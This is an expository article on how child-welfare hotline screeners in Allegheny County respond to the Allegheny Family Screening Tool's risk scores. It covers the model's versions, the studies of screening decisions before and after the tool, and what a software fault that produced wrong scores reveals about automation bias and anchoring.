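# How child-welfare hotline screeners respond to the Allegheny Family Screening Tool's risk scores

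## The hotline, the score and the screener's decision

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) is a statistical model that staff at a child-maltreatment hotline use when deciding which families to investigate. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced it in August 2016. The tool uses the county's records on a family to compute a score, a whole number from 1 to 20, with 20 the highest risk. The screener, the hotline worker who takes the report, sees the score and then recommends whether to investigate (screening the report in) or not (screening it out).

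A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built the model after the county put the work out to tender in 2014. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' undated web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, it was the first tool of its kind in child welfare. Researchers have studied it closely, partly because a software fault produced many wrong scores for more than two years. The fault let them compare what screeners did with the action a correct score would have indicated.

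### From the call to the decision

Pennsylvania sorts hotline reports into two legal categories, and screeners have a choice in only one of them. Child Protective Services referrals allege physical, sexual or other abuse, and the county must investigate them all. General Protective Services referrals concern a risk of harm (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), such as unsafe or unsanitary living conditions (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *Allegheny County DHS using algorithm to assist in child welfare screening*, 2017). The county may investigate or dismiss General Protective Services referrals, which made up 11,751 of the 15,768 referrals in 2017.

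Screeners also have no discretion over some of the remaining referrals. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, excluded referrals about truancy and about families already under investigation because neither screeners nor supervisors could decide those. Research on how screeners respond to the score therefore covers discretionary referrals and provides little evidence about the gravest allegations, which go to an investigator regardless of the score.

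Suppose a teacher phones to say that a nine-year-old girl comes to school hungry and says her house has no heat. The screener asks what the teacher saw, who lives in the home and whether there are other children, and learns that the girl has a thirteen-year-old brother. The screener then looks the family up in ClientView, a program that displays the county's linked records on every child and adult in the referral. The records cover earlier child-welfare contacts, jail bookings, juvenile probation, publicly funded mental-health and drug treatment and, in the tool's first years, public benefits. Screeners had this access before 2016, and the county already required them to review the records, but they had no quick way to make sense of hundreds of entries.

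The score appears only after this. The screener enters the details into the county's case-management system and clicks to generate it. By then the screener has heard the allegation and usually read some of the file, and so already has a first impression.

The screener can recommend screening the referral out, screening it in, or a field screen, which is a visit to find out whether an investigation is warranted. The county made field screens compulsory for families with young children, at first those with a child under seven and later only those with a child under four. Cheng and Chouldechova report that it takes 25 to 35 minutes from taking the information to finishing the report for the supervisor. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) gives the processing time for a typical referral as 30 to 60 minutes.

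Accounts differ on who makes the decision. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) write in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the screener decides and needs a supervisor's approval only to close the highest-scoring referrals. The county says that supervisors make every decision after weighing the call, the score and the screener's recommendation. If the county is right, each decision in the data reflects both the screener's and the supervisor's judgment, and some overrides that appear to be the screener's may be the supervisor's.

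Screeners have also departed from the usual order of steps at least once. In late 2017, when the hotline was short-staffed and calls were rising, they began sorting reports into three piles by apparent seriousness before running the score. Some reports in the least serious pile proved to be high-risk when the AFST was run a week or two later. Frontline managers had not reported the problem, and the county admits that it was lucky to notice. Researchers later analyzed a period that includes this episode, so some of the referrals from that period were scored long after screeners first judged their seriousness.

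### How the 2016 tool computed the score

Version 1 contained two models. The placement model estimated the chance that a child would enter out-of-home care within two years if the county screened the referral in. The re-referral model estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county screened the referral out. Both were logistic regressions. Each multiplied more than a hundred facts about the child and the surrounding adults by weights learned from referrals from 2010 to 2014, added the results and converted the sum into a probability.

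The tool then turned each probability into a rank. The developers divided the predictions into twenty equal-sized groups, so each score covers five percent of child-referrals (one child on one referral). A score of 20 puts a child in the riskiest five percent but does not mean that removal is nearly certain. In the county's historical data, about half of the highest-risk children entered foster care within two years when the county investigated, compared with one percent for the lowest-risk referrals.

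Every child on the referral received two scores, whether or not the caller had named that child as a victim. The screener saw only the highest of them all. Writing P for a child's placement score and R for the same child's re-referral score, the rules were:

- shown score = the largest P or R among all the children
- mandatory flag = on, if the largest P is 18 or more

The flag labeled the referral a "mandatory screen-in". Staff could close it only if a supervisor chose to override the flag, and the county documented and reviewed these overrides. The county set the threshold for the flag to catch as many children as possible who were at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injury from abuse.

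The two rules can come apart. Give the children in the teacher's report these invented scores:

| Child | Placement score (P) | Re-referral score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Brother, 13 | 14 | 19 |
| Sister, 9 | 16 | 11 |

The screen shows 19, from the brother's re-referral score. The highest placement score is 16, so no flag appears, and the screener may recommend closing the referral in the ordinary way. Now raise the sister's placement score from 16 to 18 and leave the rest alone. The screen still shows 19, but the flag comes on. Two families with the same number on the screen can thus face different rules, and the number does not tell the screener which child produced it. (A screener who knew the rules could work out that an unflagged 18, 19 or 20 came from the re-referral model, since a placement score that high would have triggered the flag.)

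Screeners could have good reason to discount a high re-referral score. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, conceded that such a score might reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept calling about the same complaint.

Taking the maximum also pushes shown scores upward, because a household with several children has several chances at a high one. By construction, scores of 18 and above cover 15 percent of child-referrals. Yet when the second version of the tool came in, 24 percent of whole referrals met a high-risk rule that required both a score above 17 and a child below an age limit. (Whether the household maximum is fair to large families is a matter for the later discussion of racial disparities.)

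Even with correct inputs, the score was only moderately accurate. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who had the outcome above a randomly chosen child who did not. Random guessing gives 50 percent. The developers first reported 77 to 78 percent for Version 1, then found that this was too high because siblings had been split between the training and test data. The county's corrected figure for placement is 70 percent, which means the model ranks the wrong child higher in three out of ten such pairs.

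Version 1 also did not use the allegation in calculating the score. The county reasoned that the model was better at assessing long-term risk and that the screener could judge the present complaint. In the example, the cold house and the hungry child did not affect the score of 19. The allegation therefore gave screeners a legitimate reason to depart from the score and evidence that might show it was wrong.

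Some referrals had no score because the county had only demographic data on the people in the report. Staff decided those referrals as they had before 2016. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a score was shown for 92.5 percent of referrals in the deployment period they studied.

### Training and access

Before the launch, all full-time and occasional screeners attended a three-hour session on what predictive risk modeling is, how the developers had built this model and how well it predicted. Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, the ethicists whose review appears in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017), had asked for more specific training. They wanted staff to learn that the tool would misclassify some families and to guard against confirmation bias, the habit of noticing mainly what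 fits a belief they already hold.

Two months after the launch, 82 percent of screeners told Hornby Zeller Associates, the county's outside evaluator, that they felt somewhat or very well prepared. In a follow-up survey in February 2017, all respondents said they were adequately prepared. These answers measure the screeners' confidence, not whether three hours of training had equipped them to recognize a wrong score.

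The county restricts the score to screeners and their supervisors, so investigators and the courts cannot see it. In 2019 officials planned to explore wider uses, including giving it to the manager who oversees investigations. But in April 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services still wrote that no investigator or other caseworker sees the score after the decision to investigate.

One account does not fit the county's restriction. In the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, the lawyer Robin Frank discusses her clients Andrew and Lauren Hackney, whose baby the county took into custody in 2021. She says that when they asked how to get their daughter back, their caseworker replied that "the machine has labeled you as high-risk." Her account is second-hand and comes from one side of a dispute, and the caseworker may have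 been referring to the separate risk assessment that Pennsylvania requires. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the restriction was followed in every case.

The rule matters for research as well as for privacy. In several studies, researchers judge a screening decision by what investigators did next, mainly by whether they accepted the family for service (opened a case). This measure is much more useful if the investigators did not know the score.

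### Later versions and the position in 2026

Version 1 ran until the end of November 2018. Version 2 dropped the re-referral model because screeners did not think its high-scoring cases needed investigating, it added nothing to the placement model in a check against hospital injury records, and it tended to overrepresent Black children. The developers added the allegations to the inputs because screeners had asked for them. They also added birth records and removed public-benefits data, which no longer matched the data behind the original model. They replaced ordinary logistic regression with LASSO, a method that discards weak predictors. It kept 126 variables and reached an AUC of 76 percent.

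The county also stopped showing screeners the numerical score for referrals rated at the highest and lowest risk. Screeners instead see a label and a default decision, which a supervisor can overrule.

| | Version 1, from August 2016 | Version 2, from late 2018 | County's description, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | Placement and re-referral | Placement | Placement |
| High-risk rule | Placement score of 18 or more | Score of 18 or more and a child under 16 | Score of 18 or more and a child under 16 |
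| Low-risk rule | None at launch | Score of 10 or less and all children 12 or older | Score of 12 or less and all children 7 or older |
| Display under these rules | Number plus flag | Label only | Label only |

A third version soon followed, and the county's charts use its scores from July 2019 onward. The low-risk rule has since widened to cover families whose children are all at least seven, down from twelve. Most of the evidence on how screeners respond to wrong scores comes from Version 1, when they saw a number on every scored referral. It may not apply when the screen shows only a recommendation.

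The tool appears to still be in use in 2026, because the county's web page describes it in the present tense as an aid to screeners and supervisors. The page gives no version number or thresholds. It describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, which is less precise than the technical documents, since the model was trained to predict court-ordered removal from home.

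Federal interest in the tool became public in January 2023, when the Associated Press (2023) reported that several people had filed civil rights complaints the previous autumn at the urging of Justice Department lawyers. In March the Associated Press reported that the department was investigating whether the county's use of the algorithm discriminates against people with disabilities or other protected groups. Frank dates the formal opening of the investigation to February 2023; the department declined to comment to the ABA Journal. There is limited evidence about the investigation's status since then. In July 2026 PMC Intelligence Desk (2026), in *The Number That Knocks*, an advocacy newsletter, described it as open and without public findings. Without confirmation from the department, its status is best treated as unknown.

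The Hackneys separately sued the county and six of its staff in 2024, alleging that the agency conspired to take away their parental rights because of their disabilities. A federal judge later refused to dismiss the case, according to WPXI's *Federal judge clears family's federal lawsuit against Allegheny County CYF*. The article does not mention the screening tool.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and anchoring

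Psychologists call it automation bias when a person follows a machine's recommendation even though available information shows it to be wrong. This bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, the teacher's report scores a 4, and the screener closes it without noticing that ClientView lists two earlier removals from the same home. In an error of commission, someone acts on a false alarm. For example, the report scores a 19, and the screener sends an investigator even though the file shows that the adult with the long record moved out years ago.

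Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people disregard a machine's recommendation even where it would help them, typically after seeing it make a mistake. A screener who once saw a score of 20 on a report that turned out to stem from a feud between neighbors might dismiss the next 20, even though that child is in real danger.

Anchoring is subtler than either. The screener reads the whole file and weighs it honestly, but their judgment shifts toward the score. With the same file, a screener might find the cold house worrying enough to investigate after seeing a 16, but consider it a matter for the landlord after seeing a 6. Anchoring is hard to detect in a single case because the screener hasn't ignored any evidence.

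Theory gives no clear prediction about whether automation bias or algorithm aversion should dominate at a hotline. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most work on automation bias concerns diagnosis, as in cockpits and clinics, where a correct answer exists and a person could in principle find it. Work on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts of what people will do. A screener does some of both, judging facts such as whether the house has heat and forecasting whether a judge will remove the child within two years. Complex tasks and time pressure, both common at a hotline, tend to increase over-reliance. Having to answer to others tends to reduce it, and every screener reports to a supervisor.

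Whether a screener's decision matches the score doesn't prove that they are averse to the tool or defer to it. The AFST estimates one long-run risk, while the decision also depends on the call itself, recent investigations and the staff available. A screener who screens out a call scored 19 because a colleague investigated the same complaint last month may still trust the tool completely. Another who screens in a call with that score may have decided while the teacher reporting it was still talking, before seeing the score.

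## How screening decisions changed when the score was introduced

After the score was introduced in August 2016, screeners sent a larger share of high-scoring referrals to investigators and a smaller share of the rest. If they had ignored the score, the share of high-scoring referrals they sent would have stayed about the same. Their use of the score can be seen by comparing thousands of decisions, though it is rarely clear from a single one.

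The most detailed comparison comes from a 2022 analysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues, with Riccardo Fogliato as first author. It is longer than their 2020 paper on humans in the loop and covers 12,680 referrals from January 2015 to July 2016 and 10,946 from August 2016 to December 2017. The researchers kept only discretionary referrals and, in the later period, only those with a score.

| Referrals | Screened in before | Screened in after |
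|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 57% |
| Those that merited the mandatory flag | 65% | 77% |
| All others | 61% | 49% |

Before the tool was introduced, screeners sent the highest-risk group to investigation 4 percentage points more often than everyone else. Afterward, the gap was 28 points. The overall investigation rate changed much less, which the researchers attribute to the limited number of investigations the county can carry out.

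Fogliato and colleagues sorted referrals by the assessed score, which is the model's score when recalculated later with corrected inputs. They could not use the score on the screen because nobody has been able to reproduce the fault and work out what a screener would have seen in 2015. Of the 2,849 referrals after deployment that merited a flag, only 891 displayed one, so the rise from 65 to 77 percent in the second row of the table can't be due only to the rule that a supervisor must approve closing a flagged referral. Most of the 2,849 still had fairly high scores on the screen. The researchers also suggest that the tool may have led screeners to pay more attention to family history in general.

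The correlation between the assessed score and the screen-in rate rose from 0.90 to 0.98. Both correlations use the average rate at each score, and individual decisions remained much harder to predict. Screeners still closed nearly a quarter of the referrals that merited a flag and sent about half of those that didn't to an investigator.

### Why the change appears at the top of the scale

Raw percentages can mislead if the calls or the staff changed. Fogliato and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression to all 23,626 referrals, adjusting for the month of the year, the individual screener and the types of allegation. Write S for the assessed score. Let M be 1 if the referral merited the flag and 0 if not, and let D be 1 after deployment and 0 before. Without the adjustments and the terms for wrong scores, the fitted model is:

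log-odds of screening in = constant + 0.064·S − 0.216·M + D × (−0.620 − 0.002·S + 1.170·M)

The odds are the chance of screening in divided by the chance of screening out. The part in parentheses is the change at deployment. For a correctly scored referral with a score of 10 and no flag, the change is −0.64, which cuts the odds almost in half, so a 61 percent chance of investigation falls to about 45 percent. For a correctly flagged referral with a score of 19, the change is +0.51, which raises a 65 percent chance to about 76 percent.

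An extra point on the score raised the odds of investigation by about as much after deployment as before, between 6 and 7 percent (hence the coefficient of −0.002). The coefficient of 1.170 is a separate increase for referrals flagged because their placement score was 18 or more. A referral whose overall score of 19 came only from the re-referral model did not get this increase. Before the tool, a referral that would have merited the flag was slightly less likely to be investigated than another with the same overall score (hence the −0.216), but afterward it was much more likely to be investigated.

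But −0.002 is an average, and the pattern differed between low and high scores. The researchers acknowledge that their model is misspecified, meaning that its form does not fit the data well. They therefore refitted it at each score in turn, giving extra weight to referrals with nearby scores. Before the tool was introduced, decisions had followed the score at the low end of the scale but hardly at all at the high end. Afterward, they followed it about equally throughout. One plausible reading is that screeners could already tell low-risk families from moderate-risk ones, and that the tool helped them separate high risk from very high risk.

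Screeners also differed from one another. When the researchers repeated the exercise for seven individual screeners, four followed the assessed score more closely after the tool was introduced. The other three did not, but their decisions had already been in line with it. One of those three had seldom screened in flag-level referrals before the tool and did so far more often afterward.

To check whether screeners' decisions were already moving closer to the model's risk scores, the team ran a placebo test comparing 2015 with the first seven months of 2016, when nobody had the tool. Screen-in rates in the two periods were similar across the whole range of scores. Staff turnover can't fully explain the later shift, since it also appeared among screeners who handled at least 500 referrals both before and after the tool was introduced. A narrower comparison, of May to July 2016 with December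 2016 to February 2017, gave an even larger flag coefficient of 1.528, though from only 3,850 referrals.

### The different rates in the 2020 paper

The conference paper reports noticeably different figures. De-Arteaga and colleagues found an overall screen-in rate of about 45 percent both before and after the score was introduced. For referrals that merited the flag, the rate rose from 58 percent to 71 percent. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, but differences between the samples may account for some of it.

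The 2020 sample had 11,802 referrals with a score displayed, compared with 10,946 in the 2022 paper for the same months, so the exclusions evidently changed. That change can't explain the whole gap. Even if screeners had closed all of the roughly 850 referrals missing from the later sample, adding them back would lower the 57 percent only to 53 percent.

The unit of analysis may explain much of the remaining difference between the 2020 and 2022 figures. The 2020 data consisted of 27,575 child-referrals, while the 2022 regression counted each referral once. If the 2020 rates were shares of children, a report about four siblings counted four times. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, counted children, and their overall rates of 48 percent before the score was introduced and 46 percent after are close to the 2020 figure.

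The two papers differ more on the rates before and after the score was introduced than on the size of the change. For referrals that merited the flag, the rate rose by 13 percentage points in one paper and 12 in the other. Combining the "before" rate from one paper with the "after" rate from the other would give a false result.

### The Stanford evaluation

Before the tool went live, Allegheny County asked for proposals for an outside evaluation in December 2015 and awarded the contract to Stanford University in early 2016, according to its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018, all on General Protective Services referrals. They excluded the tool's first four months because the county initially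 generated scores only for referrals that included a child already in its records, which left out many newborns.

Their definition of accuracy has two parts:

- A screen-in was accurate if investigators took further action, by accepting the family for service or connecting the referral to an open or reopened case. It also counted as accurate if they took no action but someone reported the child again within 60 days.
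- A screen-out was accurate if nobody reported the child again within 60 days.

| Share of children | Before | After | Adjusted change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate screen-ins, among those screened in | 42.9% | 46.6% | +2.9 (1.0 to 4.8) |
| Accurate screen-outs, among those screened out | 85.0% | 84.3% | −1.2 (−2.5 to 0.1) |
| Screened in, among all reported | 48.2% | 46.2% | −3.1 (−6.5 to 0.4) |

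The adjusted changes account for differences in the children and households reported. The gain in screen-in accuracy amounts to about 24 more accurate decisions a month, among roughly 820 children screened in. Screen-out accuracy fell slightly, with the largest drop among children aged four to six, who had just lost their automatic home visit under the county's new field-screen rule.

Whether the gain lasted depends on whether later accuracy is compared with the average before the tool or with the trend at that time. The evaluators also ran an interrupted time series analysis, which fits one line to the monthly rates before a change and another to the rates after it. The accuracy of screen-ins rose by 10 percentage points when the tool was fully in place, then fell by about half a point a month. Their coefficients imply a rate of about 51 percent in December 2016 and 44 percent by March 2018,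 barely above the average before the tool. But accuracy had also been falling before the tool, and if that decline had continued, the rate would have been about 38 percent by March 2018. The evaluators describe the improvement as persisting but partly fading.

The share of children screened in had been falling by 0.45 percentage points a month before deployment and stayed flat afterward. The evaluators concluded that the tool and its accompanying policies had halted the decline. NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group critical of child-welfare investigations, described this as widening the net of state intervention without evidence that children were safer. But the average screen-in rate was lower after deployment than before, so the charge of net-widening depends on the assumption that the earlier decline would have continued.

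The evaluators had expected the score to make screeners more consistent, because every screener would see the same number for the same referral. They tested this on the 11 screeners with at least 350 referrals in each period. Accuracy of screen-ins rose for ten of them and accuracy of screen-outs fell for all 11, though few of the individual changes were statistically significant. The variation between screeners did not change significantly. The evaluators wrote that variation in screen-in accuracy fell, but their table shows the standard deviation rising from 2.2 to 3.1 points. With so few screeners, the test could easily have missed a real change.

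The staffing data contain one much larger contrast. Before the tool, those 11 screeners as a group screened in 48 percent of children, and so did their colleagues. Afterward, the 11 screened in 53 percent and the others 36 percent. The second group included anyone who arrived or left partway through, so the figures don't show that individual screeners diverged. But the modest change in the overall average combines a rise in one group with a larger fall in the other.

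Results also differed by race. After adjustment, the accuracy of screen-ins rose by 6.5 points for white children and did not change for Black children. Allegheny County presented reduced racial disparities as a key finding in its press release *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019). In the unadjusted figures, 47 percent of screen-ins of Black children and 39 percent of those of white children met the accuracy definition before the tool, compared with 47 and 46 percent afterward. The gap narrowed because the rate for white children rose. However, the evaluators reported no large or consistent racial differences in the tool's effects.

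### What else changed, and whether the decisions improved

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the score from the effects of other changes made at about the same time. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince list several changes in county policy around deployment, although De-Arteaga and colleagues wrote in 2020 that there appeared to have been none. Besides lowering the age limit for compulsory field screens, the county began to require them for home-schooled and cyber-schooled children and for any family with four or more referrals in two years and no investigation. Frequently reported families tend to have high scores, so that last rule could by itself have made high-scoring referrals more likely to be investigated.

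Screeners' jobs also changed when the tool was introduced. Before, they mainly gathered information for supervisors, who made the decision. Afterward, they also recommended what to do. The before-and-after comparison is therefore partly between two ways of dividing the work, even after adjusting for the individual screener. Call volume was rising too, from about 1,600 children a month to about 1,900.

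The timing is some evidence that the tool caused the change. The 2020 paper's monthly chart shows screen-in rates for referrals that merited the flag rising sharply in August 2016, when the tool was deployed. The evaluators associate the policy changes with full implementation, which they date to December. If the new rules began then, they can't explain a jump in August. The placebo test can rule out an earlier drift but not another change made in the same month. Without a comparison county that kept its old procedures, the size of the score's own effect remains uncertain.

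Screeners can agree more closely with the score without making better decisions. Because the 2016 model ignored the allegation, a screener who followed it more closely could have given too little weight to an urgent complaint about a family with a short record. In the second evaluation, which covered the tool's later version, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*) listed a higher screen-in rate for "higher risk" children as an improvement in itself. If the model determines who is higher risk, that measure counts closer agreement with the model as an improvement whether or not the model is right. They also looked at what investigators did and at later referrals and removals, which are better tests.

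Investigators' decisions give some evidence that screening improved. Fogliato and colleagues found that the share of screened-in referrals accepted for service rose from 14 to 17 percent, and the share connected to a reopened case rose from 11 to 16 percent. The two outcomes together also rose from about 16 to about 19 per 100 referrals, counting those screened out, so the increases were not just the result of investigating fewer families. The additional flag-level referrals led to one of these outcomes at least as often as comparable referrals had before.

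The agency itself judges whether to open a case, and NCCPR objected to the Stanford accuracy measure because it relied on investigators' conclusions. An investigator may be more willing to open a case on a family with a long record, and a long record also raises the score. The Stanford definition also counts a screen-in as accurate if there is another call within 60 days, even if the investigator found nothing and the second caller was an angry relative making the same complaint.

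Among referrals that did not merit the flag, screeners closed 39 percent without an investigation before the tool was introduced and 51 percent after. Nobody knows what an investigator would have found in the families whose referrals screeners closed.

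## The scoring fault and what it can show about screeners

The change in decisions after August 2016 shows that screeners used the score, but it does not show what they did when the score was wrong. The software fault provides evidence of what they did in those cases, because researchers have both the shown and assessed scores for thousands of referrals.

### How the fault changed the score

When a screener clicked to generate a score, the tool queried the county's databases for facts about the children and adults on the referral. Some were counts, such as the number of earlier reports, and others were indicators, which equal 1 if something is true of a person and 0 if it isn't. According to Fogliato and colleagues, the main problem was that live queries returned 0 for counts and indicators that should have had other values. These errors were hard to distinguish from correct data because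 0 is also the right value for a family with no history.

A simplified version of the model, with invented weights, shows the effect. Suppose the sum starts at −3, each earlier report adds 0.15, an earlier removal of a child adds 0.8 and a parent's jail booking adds 0.4. A family has four earlier reports, one removal and one booking:

- With correct inputs, the sum is −3 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.4 = −1.2, a probability of about 23 percent.
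- If the queries return 0 for the reports and the removal, the sum is −3 + 0.4 = −2.6, a probability of about 7 percent.

The tool then places the lower probability in a lower band, so a family with a long child-welfare record can receive the same score as a family with almost no record.

False zeros could also push a score up. A regression with more than a hundred inputs almost certainly gives some of them negative weights, and replacing the real value of one of those inputs with a zero raises the sum. This is a likely reason some scores were too high, but the published accounts don't explain those cases.

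Some mismatches occur because the file on a family changes as a case develops. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of a different adult being identified as the perpetrator by the time the score was recalculated. They expected such changes to affect the score much less than the false zeros did, but they don't report how many mismatches came from each cause.

The tool displayed only a score, so screeners could not directly see a false zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that if the tool had listed its inputs, staff might have caught the fault, or they might instead have trusted the list and stopped checking the original records. Those records were still correct, and screeners could open them throughout.

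Cheng and Chouldechova state that screeners were not aware of the fault, but most screeners found some scores questionable. In the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), 72 percent of screeners said a score occasionally seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said this happened a moderate amount of the time. These doubts are weak evidence that screeners were detecting the fault. Version 1 did not use the allegation, so even a correctly calculated score could seem wrong to someone who had just heard an alarming call.

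### When the fault was active and which scores survive

Cheng and Chouldechova say the fault ended on February 1, 2019, thirty months after the tool launched. Researchers have both scores for only part of that time.

| Period | Scores available | Study that compares them |
|---|---|---|
| August to November 2016 | Shown and assessed | Fogliato and colleagues |
| December 2016 to December 2017 | Shown and assessed | Both |
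| January to July 2018 | Shown and assessed | Cheng and Chouldechova |
| August 2018 to January 2019 | Shown only | Neither |

The two studies share thirteen months of data, so their findings rest partly on the same decisions. Agreement between them should not count as two independent results.

The missing scores for newborns in the first four months were a separate problem, although Fogliato and colleagues say the tool displayed them as 0. Cheng and Chouldechova left these months out, while Fogliato and colleagues kept the referrals that had a score.

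The February 2019 date is slightly puzzling, because the Allegheny County Department of Human Services had already replaced Version 1 with Version 2 in December 2018. If both dates are right, the fault continued after Version 1 was replaced, perhaps because Version 2 used some of the same queries. Neither study compares shown and assessed scores after July 2018, so their evidence on wrong scores comes entirely from Version 1.

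### How many scores were wrong, and by how much

An appendix to the 2022 paper by Fogliato and colleagues sorts all 10,946 referrals from the tool's first seventeen months by error in the score and by error in the mandatory flag. A referral should have received the flag if its assessed placement score was 18 or more.

| Shown score | No flag merited, none shown | No flag merited, flag shown | Flag merited, none shown | Flag merited and shown | Total |
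|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 3,820 | 1 | 1,682 | 333 | 5,836 (53%) |
| Correct | 1,730 | 7 | 223 | 498 | 2,458 (22%) |
| Too high | 2,506 | 33 | 53 | 60 | 2,652 (24%) |
| Total | 8,056 | 41 | 1,958 | 891 | 10,946 |

More than three-quarters of the scores were wrong, and they were too low about twice as often as they were too high. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have been flagged, 1,958 (69 percent) weren't. Only 41 referrals were flagged when they shouldn't have been.

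In 230 referrals, the screen showed the correct score but the wrong flag status. This can happen because only the placement score sets the flag. In the earlier example, the brother has a re-referral score of 19 and his sister has a placement score of 18. If false zeros lower her placement score to 15, the screen still shows 19, but the flag disappears. Only about one referral in five displayed both the correct score and the correct flag status.

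The researchers nonetheless describe the errors as often mild, and other figures support this. Cheng and Chouldechova report that shown scores averaged 13.1 to 13.5 across three groups of screeners, while assessed scores averaged 14.2 to 14.6. The shown scores were therefore about one point lower on average, although errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average. Fogliato and colleagues add that only 10 percent of cases were off by more than five points. They say this when discussing referrals that merited a flag, and it is not entirely clear whether the 10 percent refers to those referrals or to the whole sample.

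A small scoring error could still change how staff had to handle a referral. If a child's placement score fell from 18 to 17 and no sibling scored higher, the flag disappeared. The displayed maximum could also hide a larger error in the placement score. De-Arteaga and colleagues found some flag-level referrals whose placement score was more than 12 points too low.

Researchers can estimate screening rates fairly precisely from the nearly 2,000 referrals with a missing flag. But there are only 41 false flags, so a few different decisions would noticeably change the estimate for that group.

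### Two comparisons that answer different questions

An experiment that gave hotline staff false scores about real children would be unethical. The scoring fault did something similar by accident, and it affected real decisions. Researchers can compare those decisions in two ways, but the results mean different things.

Consider three invented groups of 100 referrals each:

| Group | Shown score | Assessed score | Screened in |
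|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 12s | 12 | 12 | 40 |
| 18s shown as 12 | 12 | 18 | 60 |
| Correct 18s | 18 | 18 | 75 |

A researcher can test whether screeners used anything besides the score by comparing families with the same shown score but different correct scores. Screeners saw a 12 both for families whose correct score was 12 and for families whose correct score was 18. If they had decided on the number alone, they would have investigated the same share of each group. They investigated 20 more of the families whose correct score was 18, so they must have been using other information.

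To find out whether the displayed score influenced screeners, the researcher compares families with the same recalculated score. Among families whose recalculated score was 18, screeners saw the correct score for some and a 12 for others. They investigated 15 fewer families when the screen showed 12. If the two groups are otherwise alike, showing the lower score prevented 15 investigations.

Both results can be true because the same screeners partly made up for the wrong score and were partly misled by it. Either comparison alone would give an incomplete picture, reassuring at equal shown scores and worrying at equal assessed scores.

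The published studies use different comparisons. Cheng and Chouldechova hold the shown score fixed in their regression, while Fogliato and colleagues hold the assessed score fixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly group referrals by shown score, but separately examine those that merited a flag. The two regressions therefore measure different effects of a score that was too low, so the size of one estimate can't confirm or contradict the other.

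The main regressions also use only the direction of an error, so a score one point too low counts the same as one ten points too low. Fogliato and colleagues fitted another model that used the size of the error and reported similar conclusions.

A screener who overrides a mistaken score may have relied on other information without noticing the mistake. In the invented example, one screener might have read the file, seen two earlier removals and concluded that 12 was too low. Another might have decided during the call and paid no attention to the score. Both decisions look like corrective overrides in the data. Fogliato and colleagues adjust for the types of allegation, and Cheng and Chouldechova also adjust for facts such as the children's ages and whether the caller was legally required to report. Neither adjustment can capture everything a screener heard on the phone.

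### The errors were not random

The fault was more likely to lower the scores of families with long histories than those of families with short ones, because a false zero can change a score only if the true value on the family's record isn't zero. In a proper experiment, chance alone would decide which families received a wrong score, and the groups would be similar in every other way.

Fogliato and colleagues tested whether the errors were random by trying to predict the gap between the two scores from the other case data. LASSO and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, both predicted the gap moderately well and much better than guessing. Cheng and Chouldechova also found that the mix of errors differed between Black and white children.

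Fogliato and colleagues found that screeners investigated underscored referrals more often than correctly scored ones with the same assessed score, which suggests that the groups differed. If the errors were random, an artificially low score should either reduce the chance of an investigation or leave it unchanged, because seeing a low number is unlikely to make a screener more worried. The more plausible explanation is that these families had problems that the assessed score didn't fully capture.

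This can hide the number's influence. Suppose the families in the earlier example, whose 18s were shown as 12s, were more troubled than other families with an assessed score of 18. Screeners would have investigated 85 of them if the screen had shown 18. Seeing 12, they investigated 75, the same as for the families whose 18s were shown correctly. A researcher would find no difference between the groups and might conclude that the wrong number had no effect, when it had prevented ten investigations.

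Fogliato and colleagues recognize that unequal groups limit what they can infer. They say the decisions alone can't prove automation bias but can provide evidence of its absence if screeners treat correctly and incorrectly scored referrals differently. This reasoning is sound if automation bias means following the score regardless of everything else, but such a difference doesn't rule out the subtler influence of anchoring.

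Neither the county nor the researchers have been able to reproduce the fault, so they can't identify which referrals from 2015, before the tool's launch, it would have underscored. Screeners saw no scores that year, so if they also investigated those referrals unusually often, the difference must have come from the families. Subtracting it from the difference found after the launch would give a better estimate of how the wrong scores affected screeners' decisions.

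Another common method, regression discontinuity, compares cases just above and just below a cutoff and assumes they are otherwise nearly identical. Fogliato and colleagues rejected it because many of the model's inputs are counts and yes-or-no facts, which make the underlying risk estimate move in jumps. Families on either side of a cutoff may therefore differ in whether a child has been removed before. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that future research could use the fault as a natural experiment to study trust in the tool, but warn that this would be difficult because the errors were not random.

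### What the assessed score measures

A shown score is called "too low" only because it was lower than the recalculated, or assessed, score, which is itself an imperfect model's estimate. A referral shown as 12 might have an assessed score of 18 because the mother had drug treatment and jail bookings many years ago. If the caller describes a minor problem and the file shows no trouble since then, closing the referral may be the right decision, although it would count in the data as a failure to correct the score.

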